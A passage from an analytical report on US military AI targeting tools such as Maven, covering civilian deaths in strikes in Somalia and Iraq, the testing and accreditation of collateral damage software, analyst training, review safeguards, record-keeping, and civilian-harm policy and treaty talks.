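Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If the average had stayed at 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths come from the higher average.

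That second part is weak evidence of any change. One in 7 of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in 5 of 153 is about 31. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large between the two periods would occur by chance roughly one time in four. A few very deadly strikes could also move the average.

The increase in strikes has a strong explanation other than Maven. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump signed a directive that made parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Before that, US forces could usually target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they believed was a member, with less coordination between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Bot Mutiny adds that the old rules had required near certainty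 that the target was present and that no civilian would come to harm. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

The timing suggests that the first rise in US strikes in Somalia owed more to the rules than to Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 after the directive and 47 in 2018, about four a month in both periods. The pace therefore jumped before Maven arrived and barely changed in Maven's first full year. It rose again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Maven may have contributed to that second rise, since finding more targets was one of its purposes, but nobody outside the military can tell.

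Comparing the two windows also understates the effect of the rules, because the "before" window includes nine months when the looser rules already applied. A better comparison would separate the periods before March 2017, from then until December 2017, and afterwards. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be better still, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's part in the harm.

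These numbers do support his more cautious conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir told him that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If Maven had clearly made strikes in Somalia safer, deaths per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed them up, as the looser rules may have. Maven's poor results in unfamiliar terrain may not apply to Somalia, because its developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

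Critics could test the El Buur announcement because it included a number, but outsiders can now check even less. In spring 2025 Africa Command said it was "temporarily refraining" from publishing casualty estimates while the new administration settled its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The command was still publishing none in December 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

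The Pentagon can still acknowledge heavy civilian losses. In August 2026, after Airwars had documented the bombing campaign in Yemen strike by strike, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks there in 2025 (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a 20-year-old construction student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard the noise and went outside. A missile hit a parked car a few metres from him and killed him. His brother Anmar told Airwars that the family took two days to gather his remains.

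Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. In late 2024 the military found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). A report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man. The US Air Force's chief of staff sent the family a letter of condolence without an explanation, and Anmar says they received no compensation.

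Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) argues that, if both statements are right, this was the first time a military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. When Airwars and The Independent put this to Central Command, a spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore described.

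The two answers can both be true, but only if the first means very little. If the records do not show which strikes used AI, an investigator who finds no sign of it has learned nothing. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says the assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets. Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that the answer implied the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike.

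Dorsey's reading is plausible but may go too far, because the record of this strike could exist in a system that the spokesperson's office did not search. Moore's remark is also broad. Software that marks "where there might be threats" across a region may have flagged the car, a nearby building or nothing in al-Qaim. The claim that AI helped to kill al-Rawi is therefore unproven, as it partly is for the men in the car at Barisha, and only the military can settle either case.

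Central Command also said that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. This may well be correct, since the method leaves out unpredictable passers-by and al-Rawi came out of his house because of the attack. But if investigators check only whether staff followed the method, they will clear every strike of this kind. If the estimate for the parked car was zero, the strike belongs with those that killed someone after staff had predicted no harm, whether or not software chose the car.

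## Testing the tools, training the analysts and keeping records

Central Command found no error in the estimate for the strike that killed al-Rawi. Such a finding is only as reliable as the software behind the method and the analysts who use it. Armed forces check both before a strike, but they check newer software much less thoroughly than older tools.

### Accrediting an estimation tool

Engineers *verify* a program by checking that it calculates what its designers intended, and *validate* it by comparing its results with reality. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the program is good enough for a stated purpose.

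The JTCG/ME does most of this work for US collateral damage estimation, producing the radius tables and validating the tools that use them. Under the 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it also accredits tools that estimate how much walls and other buildings shield civilians. The Joint Staff's targeting division oversees the development of automated tools so that software, training and policy match. NGA separately validates the program that measures a target's coordinates, according to DOT&E.

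Much of the evidence comes from live tests. The US Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren (NSWCDD, 2021) described one in which engineers set off a bomb in the soil beneath a concrete-block building and recorded the debris. It was one of eight such tests in less than a year.

The software must also be updated when the rules change. In fiscal year 2025, developers updated the DCiDE estimation tool to match the 2024 edition of the Joint Chiefs' instruction. A unit running an older copy could calculate correctly but follow outdated rules. The record of an estimate should therefore name the software version and the editions of the radius tables and the instruction.

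The JTCG/ME has also begun to collect data that could be used to test the tools against real strikes, as the 2010 and 2018 studies recommended. DOT&E reports that in 2025 the group linked its strike repository to sources of mission reports, weapon data and video for Central Command and Africa Command. One stated aim is to validate the weapon-effects tools. But DOT&E does not list findings on civilian casualties among the data, so the repository may show how far a bomb landed from its aimpoint but not whether it killed civilians.

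### Software that changes after the test

A calculator is easy to retest after an update. Engineers can keep 500 sample cases with known answers, run the new version on all of them and trace every difference to a change in the code or the tables. An analyst can also check a single result against the printed tables.

Retraining a detector can change its answer on any image. Suppose an old version gets 50 of 500 test images wrong and a new version gets 40 wrong. The old version could have been right on 25 of those 40. Analysts who had learned to distrust the old version around barns might now need to distrust the new one around bus stations, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

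If testers check 300 labels and find none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks. At a 1 percent error rate, a million detections would include 10,000 wrong labels.

Language models are harder still to test. A model may summarise the same reports differently when asked twice, and there is no single correct summary to compare with. Testers could write 100 sets of reports, each containing one fact that ought to change the decision, for example that all the evidence comes from one informant. They would then request each summary several times and count how many keep that fact. The results would be weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of reports, and the testers would have to repeat the test after each update.

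Testing also takes time. If a supplier updates a model every month and approval takes 90 days, as NGA's validation of detection models does, the approved version is about three updates behind when it is certified. A command can keep using the approved version without updates, but its known faults will remain. Alternatively, it can run a short test on every update, which will catch fewer faults.

The Pentagon has few people to do such work. Its test office reported that it lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapon systems against emerging technologies, including AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). Four months later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half, according to the watchdog group POGO. The department also removed from its website the links to the office's annual reports,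 which are the source of much of what outsiders know about DCiDE. It described the removal as a security measure, though POGO found that the files remained available for a time.

### Five days of training

The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out how analysts learn the method. Eleven schools use it, including those of NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands. The syllabus confirms that the US method still has five levels and cites the July 2024 edition of the Joint Chiefs' instruction, which is not public.

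The course lasts five days and takes about 40 hours, including reading. Each level has its own lesson, from one hour for level 1 to three hours for the casualty estimate at level 5. Students also complete 28 practical exercises. They then take a practical exam and a written exam and must score at least 80 percent on each. A student who fails either exam must retake the whole course.

The exams test the method rather than the software. In the practical exam, students have 90 minutes if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. A one-hour lesson on automation comes after both exams. The Joint Targeting School says that the lesson is neither tested nor required for qualification, because the software available differs between schools. In 2009, students spent four hours on an automated tool. The actual drop in time spent on software may be smaller than these figures suggest,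 since DCiDE is on the list of course materials and students may also use it in the exercises.

Teaching analysts the method first has advantages. An analyst who has worked through 28 cases is more likely to notice when a program draws a circle of 14 metres but the table gives 140. The analyst can also keep working when the network fails and explain to a commander why an estimate is high.

But the course gives students little practice at finding the software's mistakes. Suppose DCiDE loads the civilian buildings from a database that lacks the house 30 metres from the workshop. A student who had learned only the method would agree with the program's wrong answer. None of the lesson descriptions mentions detectors, language models or automation bias. The lesson list also omits positive identification, which is mainly other people's job, so a qualified CDE analyst may know little about how the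 target got its label.

Under the 2015 standards, a graduate may not make estimates for real operations until the unit certifies that the analyst can use its own tools and has made accurate estimates under the supervision of a certified analyst. Most analysts presumably learn the software at this stage, so the quality of that training depends on the unit. Analysts who go twelve months without making an estimate must recertify. The standards do not list a new software version as a reason to recertify.

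In December 2015 the Joint Chiefs swapped the meanings of "qualified" and "certified." "Qualified" now means that someone has passed the course, and "certified" means that a unit has cleared them to work. In earlier files, "certified" means only that the person passed the course.

### Safeguards at the screen

A platform can prompt reviewers to record their own judgement before it shows them the software's classification. If an analyst describes a workshop as "furniture business, some night traffic" and the software then labels it "weapons store", the disagreement is on record and somebody has to resolve it.

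The evidence for this safeguard is mixed. In the experiments on reliance, participants answered first and many still deferred to the machine. In a 2021 online experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University asked about 200 participants to make choices about meals, and tested several ways of making them think before accepting a program's advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice than when the program gave its answer with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A targeting cell under pressure would probably soon ask for such a feature to be switched off.

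Answering first also takes reviewers more than 33 hours for every 1,000 files, at two minutes a file. The rule makes little sense for alerts, because a detector is useful for sparing people a search of every image. A command could apply the rule to the most important question, what the building is used for now, and ask analysts to do a full unaided search of a random tenth of the images.

Showing the age and source of data costs much less, but designers can easily show the wrong date. A record edited yesterday to correct a spelling may carry yesterday's date, even though the evidence that the site is military dates from 2013. The relevant date is that of the oldest fact on which the identification depends. Platforms could refuse to send a file forward when that date is too old, but this would also hold up many valid targets, and staff may learn to click through the warning. No public test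 shows whether targeteers act on such displays.

A mandatory second review doubles the reviewing time, and how much it helps depends on what the second reviewer looks at. Suppose one reviewer catches 70 of 100 wrong targets. If a second reviewer independently caught 70 percent of the remaining 30, only 9 would get through. But if 20 of the 100 cannot be spotted because the file contains only old images, then the first reviewer caught 70 of the 80 that could be spotted. The second, at the same rate, catches about 9 of the other 10, and about 21 wrong targets still get through. Giving the second reviewer a fresh image, or ten minutes to search local maps and websites, would help more than having a third person review the same file.

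Commanders resist limits on volume most, because a limit means fewer strikes. If a careful review takes 40 minutes, 20 reviewers working 12 hours can handle 360 targets a day. A headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 a day has to find more reviewers, prepare the files earlier or accept less careful reviews. With a limit, it has to make that choice openly. The limit would need an exception for troops under attack, and an overseer should check how often staff use it. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs asked for a method flexible enough for the "pace and tempo of operations". That wording gives a reviewer little support for saying that the pace is too high.

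### Planting errors to test reviewers

An overseer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by putting files with known errors among the real ones. Airport security services do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

Suppose testers plant errors in 20 of 200 files and the reviewers catch 14, or 70 percent. Twenty errors are a small sample, so the reviewers' true catch rate could be higher or lower. If it were 46 percent, they would still catch 14 or more about one time in 40, and if it were 88 percent, they would catch 14 or fewer about as often. The result is therefore compatible with true rates from about 46 to 88 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval.

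This range matters when someone repeats the test. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 errors after a training course, the commander may announce an improvement from 70 to 85 percent, although luck alone could easily produce the difference. If they catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. Planting 200 errors at the same proportion requires 2,000 files, which can be spread over ten monthly tests if the staff and software stay much the same.

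Testers should also break down the total by type of error. In this example, reviewers might have caught all 10 misplaced outlines but only 4 of 10 outdated labels. The overall rate would be 70 percent, but the rate would be only 40 percent for the kind of mistake that seems to have led to the strike in Minab. Testers must also count the correct files that reviewers reject.

Testers can also use the results to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers reject 7 of the 180 unaltered files for errors that turn out to be real. If they catch 70 percent of real errors, there were about 10, and 3 got through. If the catch rate is anywhere in the full range of 46 to 88 percent, between 1 and 8 got through. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but testers probably tend to plant obvious ones.

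Planting too many errors in a test can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed about 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. If real errors are rare in a targeting cell, a test with errors in 10 percent of the files will make reviewers look better than they are.

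The greatest danger is that a planted test file could lead to a real strike. Testers should use copies on a system with no connection to any firing unit, or have the software remove the planted files before approval, with someone outside the cell holding the list. The tests take little time, since 20 extra files at 14 minutes each add less than 5 hours. Losing reviewers' trust may be a bigger problem, so commanders should tell them that tests happen, but not when.

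### Recording which tool did what

The gap in the records of the al-Rawi strike shows why each tool's contribution needs its own entry. For every output that reaches a target file, a useful log would hold:

- the tool, its exact version and its settings, such as the confidence threshold
- the images, reports or other data it used, with their dates
- the output as the user saw it, including any score
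- who opened it, when and for how long, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected it
- the reason the user gave

For a language model, the log also needs the user's request and the full text of the answer.

DOT&E describes a record-keeping tool in development called WARPATH (Workflow Application for Recording Production and Targeting History). It will receive an identification number for each strike so that staff can follow the strike through combat assessment. Other connections will collect information about strikes from operational chat logs. DOT&E does not say whether the records will show which detector or language model contributed to a target.

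Storage is a small problem, because most entries are short and can point to images stored elsewhere. The effect on analysts is a larger one. They may write less candidly if they expect investigators to read every click, and a manager could use the times in the log to push slow reviewers to work faster. A command could make rules to limit such uses. It would also have to keep logs for years, since the military sometimes confirms civilian deaths long after the strike.

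An overseer can test a log by picking ten past strikes at random and asking the unit to name every tool that contributed to each one. If the staff need weeks to answer, or have to ask the people who were on duty, the log does not work.

### The US rules on civilian harm

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian harm, which it set out in an instruction in December 2023. The Joint Chiefs added their own instruction in July 2024. Both carry out a 2022 plan of 133 actions, which the department was supposed to finish by September 2025.

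The Department of Defense had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed 7 of them by February 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as though he had. They ended the funding for a database of civilian harm that was due to start work in October 2025, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and reassigned or lost many of the staff.

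The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to 9, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). That is a cut of more than three quarters, though the department describes it as about two thirds. In May 2025 the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

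The instructions remain in effect, but the inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. The inspector general also reported that the department lacks many of the people and tools it needs to carry out the policy, and recommended a plan to meet the requirements of the law. The under secretary for policy saw no need for such a plan. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) goes further than the inspector general and treats the violation as established, as does an analysis in Just Security that draws on research by the campaign group CIVIC. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law, according to The Intercept (2026).

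While losing staff, the centre developed a map layer for Maven that shows information about civilians, and a prototype AI assistant that analyses such information. In an army exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. The Department of War gives no figure for mistakes, although these would be easy to measure by having staff check the same items without the assistant and comparing the answers.

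The database is the bigger loss for anyone who wants to test the tools. The JTCG/ME is collecting data on what the weapons did, and the database would have recorded what happened to civilians. Without both, nobody can routinely compare a casualty estimate with the actual casualties. The centre says it has started looking at existing platforms as a stopgap.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) continued its work on targeting in May 2026, when it announced an evaluation of the joint targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean.

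### Rules on autonomy

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and, for some weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use.

The directive covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Under its definition, these weapons may also find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. Software inside such a weapon is therefore covered even if it only makes suggestions. A separate platform that produces a ranked list for a headquarters does much the same job, but it appears to fall outside the directive because it is not part of a weapon. The boundary is getting harder to draw as vendors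 connect platforms to fire-control computers. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by applying the same testing rules to any software that proposes a target, but this would slow approvals for many tools.

NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. Its published rules for AI date from 2021 and apply to all its uses of the technology. The six principles include lawfulness, human accountability, and the ability to trace and understand how a system works. They set no minimum accuracy for detectors and no requirements for what logs must contain. NATO's analysts learn collateral damage estimation from the same course as American analysts, so they also get only one hour on automation and are not tested on it.

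### The talks in Geneva and elsewhere

The main UN discussions concern autonomous weapons. A group of experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and its mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's task was to agree on the *elements* of a possible instrument, so states would still have to negotiate a treaty even if the group reached full agreement. It works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Its working definition of autonomous weapons excludes most decision-support software from the talks.

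Governments disagree about whether new law is needed. Austria and many other states want a binding treaty. The United States argues that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary good practice. Russia also opposes new binding rules. In November 2025, both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported.

Voluntary agreements give more attention to decision-support tools. Under a US-led political declaration from 2023, states should test military AI throughout its life, keep documentation that their own officials can audit, and train users to avoid automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that also calls for testing and training, but the United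 States and China did not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. It says decision-support software may inform human judgement but should not replace it, and it worries about how fast such tools let armed forces act. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty and has objected to target-recommendation systems such as Lavender.

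A treaty on autonomous weapons could have almost no effect on these targeting tools, because a person formally approves each strike. For now, the requirements for the tools are mostly national, such as the accreditation of DCiDE, and each state decides whether to publish the results.
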